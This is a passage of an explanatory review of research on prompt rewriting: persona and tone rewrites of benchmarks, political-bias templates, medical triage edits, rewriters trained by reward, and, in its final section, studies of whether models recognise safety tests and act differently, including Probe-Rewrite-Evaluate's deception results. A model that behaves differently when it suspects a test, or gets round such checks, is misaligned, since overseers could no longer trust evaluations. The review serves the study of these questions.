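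Scoring could be part of the problem too. CoQA scores depend on how closely a model's answer resembles the reference answer. If rewriting a prompt in a persona's style changes "grandmother" to "grandma", a model that answers "grandma" may lose points for a correct answer.

Formal writing seems to help, but plain language is unlikely to fully explain the worst personas' results. The rewrites for the best personas read at about an 11th-grade level, while those for the worst read at an 8th-grade level and contained more hedges. The original CoQA passages read at nearly a 9th-grade level, much closer to the worst personas than to the best.

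Of the 14 personas with the worst results across all three benchmarks, nine were "less than high school-educated" and four were "elderly". These results show that models do worse on a language model's impression of how such people write, which in the soup story includes "The daughter talks English good". They don't show that models serve the people themselves badly.

Model rankings changed much less than scores. Most of the ten models moved by one or two places and a few by three or four, which fits the stable rankings that Lunardi and colleagues found with ordinary paraphrases. But the ten models differ widely in ability, so a small change in score was unlikely to reorder them. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated a crowded public leaderboard for DS-1000, where a model could fall 19 places or rise 14. The simulation changes only one model's score, however. Since the models tended to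 struggle with the same personas, most competitors' scores would also have changed, and the real changes in rank would probably be smaller.

### Political questions and the phrase in the slot

Many tests of political bias use templated prompts, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the topic. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared them with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing a description of the topic and 20 real prompts from chat logs. The two sets match in topic, purpose and intended political stance, but not sentence by sentence, because Claude did not rewrite the templates or the real prompts one by one.

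Each set had 2,700 prompts on six topics, including climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine. The prompts asked for information, an opinion or a piece of writing, and each was meant to be neutral or to favour one side. GPT 5.4 mini answered them all. Three judge models rated each answer from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral and either end is wholly one-sided.

The model's average answer to neutral prompts was 0.48 away from neutral with templates and 0.07 away with Claude's prompts. A researcher using templates would conclude that the model has clear political leanings, while one using Claude's prompts would find almost none.

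Climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the two methods. On the other four topics, answers to neutral templates were only about 0.09 from neutral on average. The difference is clearest for neutral requests for information about climate change, where answers scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with Claude's prompts (negative scores lean towards treating climate change as urgent). Grok 4.3 showed a similar gap of 1.25 points.

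Chalkidis traces the problem to the phrase in the slot, called the filler. The same set of fillers has to fit every template, and each filler needs a neutral version and one for each side. The neutral filler for the war is "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", and the other two versions add "being justified" or "not being justified". These phrases are grammatical, but a model may take "invasion" as a sign that the user condemns the war. The neutral climate filler, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", similarly suggests that the problem is serious enough to need a response.

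An earlier version of the climate filler began with "the severity of" and produced even more one-sided answers. That is good evidence for the explanation, because only the filler changed. The main comparison already uses the milder wording.

But Claude's prompts aren't a perfectly neutral reference point either. Claude was told that a neutral writing request should ask for "balanced, nuanced, even-handed content". A model that responds with a balanced essay is following instructions, so the essay reveals little about the model's own leanings. This could explain much of the gap for climate writing requests, which scored −1.56 with templates and −0.06 with Claude's prompts. The gap for information requests is harder to explain this way, because the instructions for those only ruled out loaded terms and leading assumptions. Treating 0 as the unbiased score on climate change is also questionable,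 because an accurate summary of the science will describe the problem as serious, and the scale may count that as a lean.

Real prompts could show which method is closer to the truth, but there were too few to compare all 54 combinations of topic, purpose and stance. Most combinations had fewer than 20, and the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel had four in total, so Chalkidis left real prompts out of this part of the study. Seven combinations, all neutral, had more than 50. They included information requests about climate change (104 prompts) and Ukraine (82), where the two methods disagreed strongly. Running just those prompts would have been a useful partial test.

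So far, the main evidence for Claude's prompts is that they look more realistic than templates. Three people ranked sets of three prompts (one real, one from Claude and one from a template) by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Real prompts took 39% of first places, Claude's 36% and templates 25%. The raters agreed only weakly, and 83% of their rankings contained ties. A prompt can also look realistic and still get an unrepresentative answer.

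When the prompts took a side, the two methods differed by almost as much (0.41 points on average), but the direction varied. Templates produced a stronger lean than the other method for information requests that favoured immigration (−1.62 compared with −0.78) and a weaker one for requests that favoured AI adoption (−0.28 compared with −1.00). Because fillers can strengthen the user's intended stance or work against it, researchers can't apply a single correction to old results from templates.

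### Patient messages with a few words added

Medical questions are a harder test because a small change in wording can affect whether a model tells someone to see a doctor. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in gender and style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that covers tone and gender, but not typos. It builds on *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 study with the same lead author.

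GPT-4o edited patients' messages very lightly, adding at most one or two words per sentence to change the tone. It added words such as "really" and "very" for a "colorful" tone, and "maybe" and "I think" for an "uncertain" one. In the colorful version, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". In other versions, GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender.

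Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they should get a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions, with three reading each version. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of the physicians who read the original message. The scores below are averages over the three questions for AskDocs, a set of posts from a medical forum on Reddit.

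| Accuracy on AskDocs | Original | Gender removed | Colorful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 82.8% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85.8% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 55.4% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

GPT-4o lost about 10 percentage points when a few added words made the tone more colorful, and Qwen lost about 14. But removing the patient's gender, which leaves the tone alone, had a similar effect. Qwen lost 12.5 points that way, and DeepSeek lost more than it did under either change of tone. Gender can matter medically, so a neutral paraphrase would have been a better control, but the result suggests that much of the fall on AskDocs has little to do with tone. But in the study's smaller set of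 messages from cancer patients, Qwen scored lower with a colorful tone (69.5%) than with gender removed (81.0%).

The physicians' scores fell too, by about 3 to 5 points, probably in part because of the scoring method. Each physician's vote helped decide the correct answer for the original messages, which raised the physicians' scores on them, but the answer was already fixed for the edited versions. The models never had a vote, so comparing their losses with the physicians' probably understates how much more sensitive the models were.

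Gourabathina and colleagues also looked only at cases in which most physicians gave the same answer to both versions, to rule out edits that changed the medical facts. This works like an entailment filter with human judges, and for the changes in tone it removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the tone. Averaged over all four kinds of edit, including those to gender, DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points and Qwen 13.0, but GPT-4o lost only 3.6, Llama 3.5 and MedGemma 1.3. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this stability is expected because the researchers selected cases where most physicians' answers stayed the same. The models' losses are more informative because they show models changing their advice on those same cases.

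Even these cases may include small changes in meaning. One cancer patient's "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing" in the uncertain version, which sounds milder. The physicians wanted to see the patient either way, but four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test. In another case, where a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, the uncertain version led all five models to recommend a test that neither they nor the physicians had recommended before.

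### Large averages and hidden changes

The largest effects in these studies are the shift of more than one point on some neutral political questions and the losses of over 10 points by Qwen and DeepSeek on medical questions. The political shift depends heavily on what the inserted phrase implies, and any edit to the prompt may cause some of the medical losses. The differences between hedged and direct workplace requests are small, as are most of the changes in benchmark rankings. Persona effects fall in between. They look large when researchers compare the best and worst quarters, but a typical user would probably see a smaller difference.

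Effects that go in different directions are easy to mistake for small ones because they cancel out in an average. Suppose adding "maybe" to 100 patients' messages changes ten recommendations from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" and another ten the other way. The share of patients told to see a doctor stays the same, although 20 patients get different advice.

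## What changes when the rewriter adds detail the user did not give?

When a prompt leaves something out, a rewriter often elaborates, filling the gap with an assumption about what the user wants. This can improve the answer if the assumption is right, but a wrong assumption can lead the model to answer a question the user didn't ask.

Suppose a user types "whats the average salary here: 30k, 32k, 35k, 36k, 217k". Two rewriters might elaborate on this in different ways:

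- "I'm planning the budget for a team of five who earn 30k, 32k, 35k, 36k and 217k. What is the mean salary?" The correct answer is 70k.
- "I have a job offer from a company whose five employees earn 30k, 32k, 35k, 36k and 217k. What does a typical employee earn?" The best answer is the median, 35k.

Both rewrites are reasonable, and it's unclear from the original prompt which is right. A model that received the original could give both figures or ask what the user needs. Either rewrite removes the ambiguity that would lead it to do so.

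### What a rewriter cannot know

When a rewriter sees only the prompt and the conversation, any detail it adds about what the user wants comes from its general expectations about people who write such prompts, not from new information about this particular user. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) formalizes this by treating the prompt $x$ as a partial description of the fully specified intent $z$ that the user has in mind, so $x$ gives only a probability $p(z \mid x)$ for each possible intent.

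A theorem called the data processing inequality says that rewriting can't improve on this. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) states it loosely as "post-processing cannot increase information". Write $Z$ for the user's intent, $X$ for the prompt and conversation, $X'$ for the rewritten prompt, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the rewriter has no other source of information about the user, then

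$$I(Z; X') \le I(Z; X)$$

Suppose 70% of people who send the salary prompt want the mean. A rewriter that always assumes the mean will be right for 70% of them, but the prompt doesn't show which 70%. A rewriter that picks the mean 70% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Rewriting can still help despite this limit. The rewriter may make a better guess about the typical user than the target model would, and it can spell out something that the conversation implies but a weak target model would miss. The limit also doesn't apply when the rewriter has another source, such as the user's past conversations or the user's reply to a question. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) likewise treats rewording a request as a different task from getting the user to supply what is missing.

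Researchers can rarely check a rewriter's assumptions, because they don't know what the user wanted. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, solved this problem by giving each of 1,893 participants a target image to reproduce. Participants made at least ten attempts, writing prompts for an image model. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt.

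Without prompt rewriting, DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a measure of image similarity. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, that advantage was reduced by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), to 0.0069. The researchers read the rewrites and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

People who used DALL-E 3 without rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group did, and about half of their advantage came from their prompts rather than from the better model. More detail was therefore not a problem in itself. But these people could look at the target image as they wrote, which GPT-4 could not see.

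Copying an image is an unusually strict task, since almost any invented detail makes the copy worse. Someone who just wants a nice picture of a cat might welcome the added detail. However, the experiment may understate the harm, because GPT-4 still changed some prompts in the group that was supposed to have no rewriting.

### Rewriting prompts that led to bad answers

A study from Microsoft and the University of Maryland reached a much more favourable result with real conversations. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, used the following procedure:

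1. They selected WildChat conversations in which the user was dissatisfied with an answer. The five most common categories, such as software questions and writing tasks, contained about 4,900 conversations.
2. A rewriter read the prompt that had led to the bad answer, along with the conversation up to that point. It judged how much the prompt needed to change, rewrote it if necessary, and listed any assumptions it had to make about the user's goals.
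3. A chatbot answered the rewritten prompt. In the main experiment, the same model was both rewriter and chatbot.
4. GPT-4o, as the judge model, compared the original prompt and its logged answer with the rewritten prompt and its new answer, in random order.

| Rewriter | Chatbot | New version won | New version lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 36.5% | 63.1% |
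| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| Ministral-3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 31.8% |

Five of the researchers also compared 100 of the pairs, with two people rating each pair. Their average rating was a tie for 23% of pairs, while GPT-4o, the judge model, called no ties and gave the most extreme score possible in 82% of cases. With the ties left out, people and GPT-4o agreed moderately well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

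The comparison behind the 79.6% has a serious flaw as evidence for rewriting, because Sarkar and colleagues chose the original answers for having failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a second attempt at the same prompt would probably have been better on average. The new answers may also have come from a better model than the original ones, which came from whichever version of ChatGPT the user had at the time.

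Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often new GPT-4o answers to the original prompts beat the logged ones. Without that control, their results can't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of a second attempt by a different model. The choice of chatbot matters a lot. With Llama-3-8B as the rewriter in both cases, changing only the chatbot raised the win rate by 22 percentage points.

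In the three rows with GPT-4o as the chatbot, the win rate ranges from 58.9% to 79.6% depending on the rewriter, so the rewrite makes a difference. But we can't tell whether any of the rewriters helped without knowing how often GPT-4o's fresh answers to the original prompts would have won. If that win rate were 50%, all three rewriters helped, but if it were 70%, the two small models made the prompts worse. Sarkar and colleagues' conclusion that small models can be effective rewriters depends on this missing number.

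The judging may also favour added detail. The judge model saw only the earlier conversation and the two possible endings, each a prompt followed by its answer. A detailed prompt with an answer that fits it could therefore look like a success even if the user wanted something else. The judge did not see the user's next message, a complaint about the original answer, which might have shown whether the rewriter had guessed correctly.

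The researchers found assumptions in 74 of the 100 rewrites they checked, and rated them "very" plausible in 65% of those cases. But plausible assumptions didn't clearly lead to more wins. Among the rewrites that lost, one assumed that the user had Excel 2016 and another that the user wanted results in a particular data format. Of the rewrites, 74% scored high on preserving the user's intent, 21% were in between and 5% scored low. Most of the rewrites that clearly succeeded had only improved the structure or made the prompt more concise, without adding anything.

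Rewriting also seemed to work better later in a conversation. With GPT-4o, rewriting won 78.3% of comparisons in conversations with fewer than five turns and 83.0% in longer ones. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 68.2% to 81.2%. This is consistent with the information limit, because a longer conversation reveals more about the user. But the chatbot could read the same conversation, so its answers to the original prompts might have improved as well. Sarkar and colleagues recommend that a model ask a follow-up question early in a conversation instead of guessing.

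The models in this study are now old. Newer models may rewrite prompts better, or may understand vague prompts so well that rewriting helps them less. The win rates would therefore be a poor guide to current products even if the study had included the missing control.

### Rewriters that could see the correct answer

Two studies from 2026 report large gains from making benchmark questions more specific. In both, the rewriter had access to the correct answer, which a rewriter in a product never has.

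Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a model to find underspecified questions in four question-answering benchmarks. It flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions, but these shares are rough because the model was right on only 77% of a set of expert-checked questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions, and each answered the other's rewrites. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the reference answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%.

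The question in the paper's title shows where the added detail came from. The reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is the second division of English football, and Manchester City was in the division above when the benchmark came out in 2019. A rewriter given only the question would probably have specified the second division, which would have made the reference answer even harder to reach. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the advantage and present their results as an upper bound.

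Majurski and Matuszek (2026) report in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* that rewriting raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 13.9% to 37.2% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. According to the abstract, the rewriter used background text with the answer removed, but according to the methods section, it also received the correct answer. A judge model screened out rewrites that gave away more of the answer than the original question did.

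This screening doesn't remove every hint. One original question was what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewriter changed it to which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. Neither the original question nor the background text indicates that the answer should be a part of the spectrum, so the rewriter probably got this from the answer. The new question doesn't reveal the answer, but it shows what kind of answer the target model should give.

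The gain disappeared when a model rewrote a question and answered it in one step. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering need to be separate steps. A simpler explanation is that a model taking the test presumably couldn't see the correct answer while it rewrote the question. Testing a separate rewriter that can't see the answer would show which explanation is right.

### Training a rewriter on the quality of answers

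Developers can train a rewriter by reinforcement learning instead of relying only on a written instruction. The rewriter produces a prompt, a scoring rule called the reward grades the result, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. The details the rewriter learns to add therefore depend on what the reward measures.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, trained a rewriter called PPOpt that reads a user's past conversations, writes a profile of the user and then rewrites the new prompt to fit that profile. One part of the training reward measures how well the profile matches the simulated user's true characteristics. For the other part, a judge model that is given those characteristics compares the answer to the rewritten prompt with a fresh answer to the original prompt. The same target model writes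 both answers, a control that Sarkar and colleagues lacked.

On simulated users, PPOpt raised the average personalisation score from 5.41 to 7.20, while the task completion score fell from 8.48 to 8.26. On data from real interactions, personalisation rose from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35, depending on the rewriter model, and task completion fell by 0.1 points or less. Ma and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of rewriter and target model. Personalisation improved in all of them, but task completion fell in ten, rose in four and stayed the same in one.

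These gains are consistent with the information limit, because past conversations contain information about the user. The small losses in task completion suggest that a prompt can fit the person better while making the task slightly harder, though many of the differences are small enough to be noise. All the scores come from judge models, so it's unclear how much of the improvement users would notice.

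A rewriter that doesn't know the user has to learn what tends to work for everyone. Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, in *TAPR* (2026), trained one with the reward

$$R = \alpha\,T(y, y^*) + \beta\,Q(\tilde p)$$

where $T$ measures how well the target model's answer $y$ matches the reference answer $y^*$, and $Q$ is a judge model's score for the rewritten prompt $\tilde p$ itself. The judge checks that the prompt keeps the original meaning and follows common advice on writing prompts. Both parts have equal weight.

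In the main experiments, the rewriter changed only each task's general instruction. One trained rewriter turned "Answer the question" into a request for a paragraph of 50 to 75 words or three to five bullet points, with evidence or examples. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 56.3% to 62.2%, but nobody had asked for bullet points or evidence, and a user who wanted a one-word answer would have to find it in a longer response. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose at best from 82.4% to 83.6%, a difference small enough to be chance in a test of 1,000 problems.

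When trained without $Q$, the rewriter left the instructions almost unchanged, and accuracy on Natural Questions was 57.2%, compared with 59.2% when it was trained with both parts. Much of the added detail therefore seems to come from the judge's criteria for a good prompt. Savolainen and colleagues warn that the rewriter may have learned to satisfy those criteria more than to improve answers. In one training run, the rewriter turned "Summarize the text" into a request for a family-friendly joke, and the target model told jokes instead of summarising the articles.

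Another rewriter, Ma, Wang and colleagues' *QueryAligner* (2026), is trained to limit such changes. Its reward includes similarity to the original question and a penalty for dropping important details, along with the accuracy of the answer and the target model's style preferences. With GPT-4o mini as the target model, QueryAligner scored 54.8% on Natural Questions, against 53.7% for telling the model to rephrase the question before answering. Similarity is an imperfect safeguard, however, because the two salary rewrites are about equally similar to the original and only one can be what the user meant.

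All of these rewards grade a single answer, which encourages guessing. If 70% of users want the mean salary, a rewriter gets credit 70% of the time by always specifying the mean. If it instead leaves the statistic unspecified so that the target model responds with a clarifying question, it gets no credit if training stops before the user can reply.

Other developers reward models for asking good questions instead. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to ask for clarification either did so every time or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with a reward based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. They used a second reward to train it when to ask and when to answer directly.

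A written checklist of what each kind of task requires can also help. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), models with such a checklist asked users for missing information over as many as ten turns. Scores rose by about 33 percentage points on programming tasks with missing details and 14 points on incomplete maths problems. Unlike a rewriter's guess, the user's answers add new information, but answering takes the user's time.

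### Testing the model and testing the product

Companies give developers different amounts of control over the detail a rewriter adds. With Anthropic's prompt improver, developers can supply information missing from the original prompt by describing what was wrong with earlier answers and attaching examples of ideal ones, and they review the new prompt before using it. Image tools usually work without such feedback or examples, though OpenAI's returns the revised prompt to developers. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds detail to prompts for the image model Imagen. The tool is on by default for some versions, and developers can switch it off, but they see the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

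If a product rewrites prompts before answering, a test of the product measures something different from a test of the model inside it. For example, ChatGPT's deep research feature clarifies and rewrites the user's prompt, but the API leaves out both steps. According to OpenAI, the research model in the API won't ask for more context or fill in missing information, and starts work on whatever prompt it receives.

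A researcher who sends vague prompts to the API may therefore get reports that miss the point, and conclude that deep research handles vague requests badly. The same prompts might produce good reports in ChatGPT because users get a chance to explain what they want. Conversely, good results in ChatGPT don't show that the research model will do well in another company's product that skips the clarifying step.

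The product test also has more sources of variation. Someone has to answer the clarifying questions, and a user simulator may give more detail than a real person would. The rewriter can produce a different prompt each time, and Microsoft warns that with DALL-E 3 this can lead to many different images from a single original prompt.

Some researchers might instead improve the prompts first and then test the bare model on them. This hides any failure to ask for clarification, because the improved prompts no longer have gaps to ask about. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts lack something essential. Model A asks about all 30, gets replies and answers every prompt correctly. Model B never asks and guesses right for half of the 30, so it gives 85 users what they wanted. If a rewriter first fills all 30 gaps, also guessing right half the time, and both models answer the rewritten prompts perfectly, both score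 100%.

The test no longer shows that model A is better. It also doesn't detect that 15 users would get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask, because the answer key is based on the rewriter's assumptions.

Safety tests can have the same problem. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, the rewriter sometimes made explicit or inappropriate writing requests acceptable, often by changing the user's intent completely. A product with this rewriter might produce less harmful content than the model alone. But a harmless answer to the rewritten request doesn't show whether the target model would have refused the original, which matters to developers who use that model without the rewriter.

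## Does making a safety test read like ordinary use change how models behave?

Models often behave differently when researchers rewrite a safety test to read like ordinary use, but the reason is unclear. In the best-known experiment, the researchers also changed the task, and studies from 2026 have found conflicting results on whether models behave better or worse when they stop suspecting a test.

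### How well models recognise tests

In *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025) collected 198 chat prompts and agent transcripts, some from benchmarks and some from real use. Three people rated how real each one looked, and models answered the same question in 162 wordings. The ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the average human rating at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent transcripts. That is a close match, since the human raters' correlations with one another ranged from only 0.38 to 0.67. Multiple-choice options, artificial file names and words such as "testbed" often revealed that something was a test. In a follow-up study of agent tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript 95% of the time.

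Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt the suspicion that it is. Linear probes avoid this problem because they don't require asking it anything. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

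In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still labelled prompts as tests even when the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, said they were talking to real users. The wording of the prompts seemed to outweigh that statement, so it is sensible to try rewriting them.

### Small gains in realism, large changes in behaviour

In Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate, Xiong and colleagues used a linear probe to pick the most realistic of seven rewrites for each of 371 role-play prompts. The probe, which came from Nguyen and colleagues, scores each prompt using one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. In validation, it ranked a random real prompt above a random test prompt about 82% of the time. Scores of at least 0.103 counted as deployment-like, meaning closer to real use than to a test.

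Rewriting raised the mean score from 0.056 to 0.073, the 30% increase reported in the abstract, but both means are far below the threshold. The share of deployment-like prompts rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so the probe still classified nearly three quarters of the final prompts as tests.

The behaviour of the target models changed much more. The table shows how many answers received each label before and after rewriting.

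| Target model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The fall in deception was statistically significant for every model except GPT-OSS 20B. The abstract describes Claude's 29-point fall as the largest, but Llama's was 39 points and Gemini's was 36.

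On the original prompts, 55% of Claude's answers and 94% of Llama's were deceptive. That isn't surprising, because many of the prompts tell the model to play someone with a reason to lie. The prompts come from research on detecting deception and weren't written to convince a model that the situations were real.

*StealthEval*, an earlier version of the paper, reported about half the effect. Deceptive answers fell by 12.4 points, while honest answers rose by 5.3 and refusals by 6.4. The average probe score rose by the same 30% in both versions, so the difference must come from something other than the average gain in realism, such as the choice of models or how answers were judged.

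Xiong and colleagues name o4-mini as the judge in one place and a panel of three other models in another, so it isn't entirely clear which judged the answers. Two people labelled 500 answers and agreed almost perfectly with the judge (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the judge applied the labels consistently, but it doesn't show that a label means the same thing before and after rewriting.

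### The awareness elasticity score

To compare models, Xiong and colleagues combined the changes into a single number, the awareness elasticity score. Each prompt earns or loses points depending on how the label of the model's answer changes:

| Before rewriting | After: honest | After: refusal | After: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Refusal | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Deceptive | +1 | +1 | 0 |

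The score is the average number of points per prompt divided by the relative rise in the mean probe score, which is 0.3. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 10 change from deceptive to honest, 20 from deceptive to refusal, 5 from honest to deceptive and 5 from honest to refusal. The total is 10 + 20 − 5 − 2.5 = 22.5 points, an average of 0.225 per prompt, so the score is 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

These weights make the score simpler than it looks. Every move out of deception earns one point and every move into it costs one, so

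$$AE = \frac{d + r/2}{0.3}$$

where $d$ is the fall in the share of deceptive answers, and $r$ is the share of answers that move from refusal to honest, minus the share that move the other way. For five of the six models, $r$ hardly matters, and the score is within 0.03 of $d/0.3$. For those models, it adds almost nothing to the fall in deception.

Claude Opus 4.1 is the exception. Its score is 1.235, but its fall in deception alone would give 0.97. The difference implies that, on balance, about half of its 117 additional honest answers came from prompts it had refused in their original form. Rewriting those prompts made Claude more willing to answer rather than less deceptive.

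Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are partly subjective. A change from deception to refusal scores the same as a change from deception to honesty, although honest answers are more useful. If changes between deception and refusal counted for half a point instead of one, Claude would score 1.01 and overtake Llama, which would drop from 1.29 to 0.93.

Xiong and colleagues defend the weights by noting that Bowker's test, a standard statistical test that doesn't use them, ranks the models in nearly the same order. But that test only detects whether answers move between labels more in one direction than the other, so it can't show whether a refusal is as good as an honest answer.

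Dividing by 0.3 doesn't make the comparison between models fairer, because the divisor is the same for every model. The probe measures how realistic the prompts look to Llama, and other models may react to different features. Llama also had the highest score, which the researchers point out may be because they chose the rewrites using its activations.

Xiong and colleagues also conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size. Their clearest evidence is that the smaller GPT-OSS model scored 0.09 and the larger one, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.75. But one pair is weak evidence for a general trend, and GPT-4.1 scored about the same as GPT-OSS 120B, although they describe it as much larger.

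The paper is also unclear about how developers should use the score. It recommends choosing models whose behaviour changes little after rewriting, but also suggests prioritising those with a positive score. A model that is completely honest on both sets of prompts would score zero.

### From playing a liar to advising one

One of the paper's examples suggests a different explanation for the fall in deception. In the original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed an important deadline and wants to avoid blame. The manager asks why. Claude Opus 4.1 blamed unexpected technical problems with some software, and the judge labelled the answer deceptive.

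In the rewritten prompt, a user has missed the deadline, is thinking about shifting the blame, and asks what to tell the manager. Claude advised taking responsibility, and the judge labelled the answer honest. The probe score rose from 0.066 to 0.121, so this is one of the minority of rewrites that looked like real use.

As in the earlier example about spreading rumours, the rewrite changed the task from playing a character to giving advice. A convincing excuse is good acting in the original, but in the rewritten version it could help a real person lie to their boss. A model that writes fiction but tends not to help people lie would give these two answers even if it did not detect that either prompt was a test.

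The same thing happens with a prompt about an athlete who took a banned substance. In the original, the model plays the athlete answering a sports committee, and in the rewrite, the athlete asks the model what to say.

These changes were deliberate. Xiong and colleagues told the rewriter to turn each scenario's question into one the narrator asks, and suggested the form "what should I say when ...?" The switch from acting to advising therefore probably affects a large share of the 371 prompts.

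The definition of a refusal may have added to the effect. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is a refusal if it "refuses, deflects, or discusses honesty/deception" instead of attempting an answer. An adviser has more reason to discuss the ethics of lying than someone playing an employee does. In four of the six models, refusals rose more than honest answers did, and some of those refusals may have been advice about honesty.

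#### The case that the meaning stayed the same

As their main evidence that the rewrites preserved the meaning, Xiong and colleagues had a model list the changes in each one and then checked all 371 themselves. This is more careful than many rewriting studies, and it probably caught most missing or invented facts. But they were checking whether the rewrites kept the original intent, and in one sense the manager example does, since someone still wants to avoid blame for a missed deadline. A reviewer could approve it on that basis without asking whether the model's own task had changed.

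They also found that larger gains in probe score went with more frequent changes from deceptive answers to honest ones or refusals, especially for Llama, Gemini and Claude. We would expect this if realism causes the change in behaviour. But people probably ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to play an employee under questioning, so a rewrite that switches fully to asking for advice may get both a higher probe score and a more honest answer, even if realism doesn't affect behaviour.

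As a control, Xiong and colleagues randomly altered sentences in the prompts. The probe rated only 15.1% of the results as deployment-like, almost the same as for the originals, which shows that the gain in probe score came from targeted rewriting. However, they report only probe scores for these prompts, not how the target models answered them, so we don't know how much deception would change after edits that don't aim for realism. A neutral paraphrase would be a better control than random alterations.

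The most informative comparison would change the task and the style separately. One set of prompts could keep the role-play but drop the labels and formal wording. Another could ask for advice in a benchmark's stiff format. If deception fell only in the advice prompts, the task would be the cause. If it also fell in the casual role-play, the case for evaluation awareness would be much stronger.

Without that comparison, the change of task seems likely to explain much of the result. Llama's deceptive answers fell by 39 percentage points, while the share of prompts that its own probe classified as deployment-like rose by only 12 points. A rise in realism too small to change the probe's classification could still affect behaviour, though. Xiong and colleagues call their results lower bounds because stronger rewriting could make the prompts more realistic, but that only follows if realism caused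 the change.

### A result that runs against its own framing

The models were more deceptive on the test-like prompts, so the original test made them look worse. The paper opens with the opposite concern, that benchmarks make models look more trustworthy than they are, and later describes benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds". In its conclusion, the paper acknowledges that its results differ from this and warns that safety tests may produce "artificially untrustworthy behavior".

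If the models had been hiding bad behaviour because they recognised a test, deception should have risen after rewriting, but it didn't. The study therefore provides no evidence for the worry that motivates most work on evaluation awareness. It doesn't refute that worry either, because these prompts ask for deception so openly that a model has little reason to think it must be honest to pass.

### Do models behave better or worse when they recognise a test?

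Some of the strongest evidence that tests overstate safety comes from experiments that changed Claude's internal state without changing the prompts. This keeps the task the same, but it can disturb the model in other ways.

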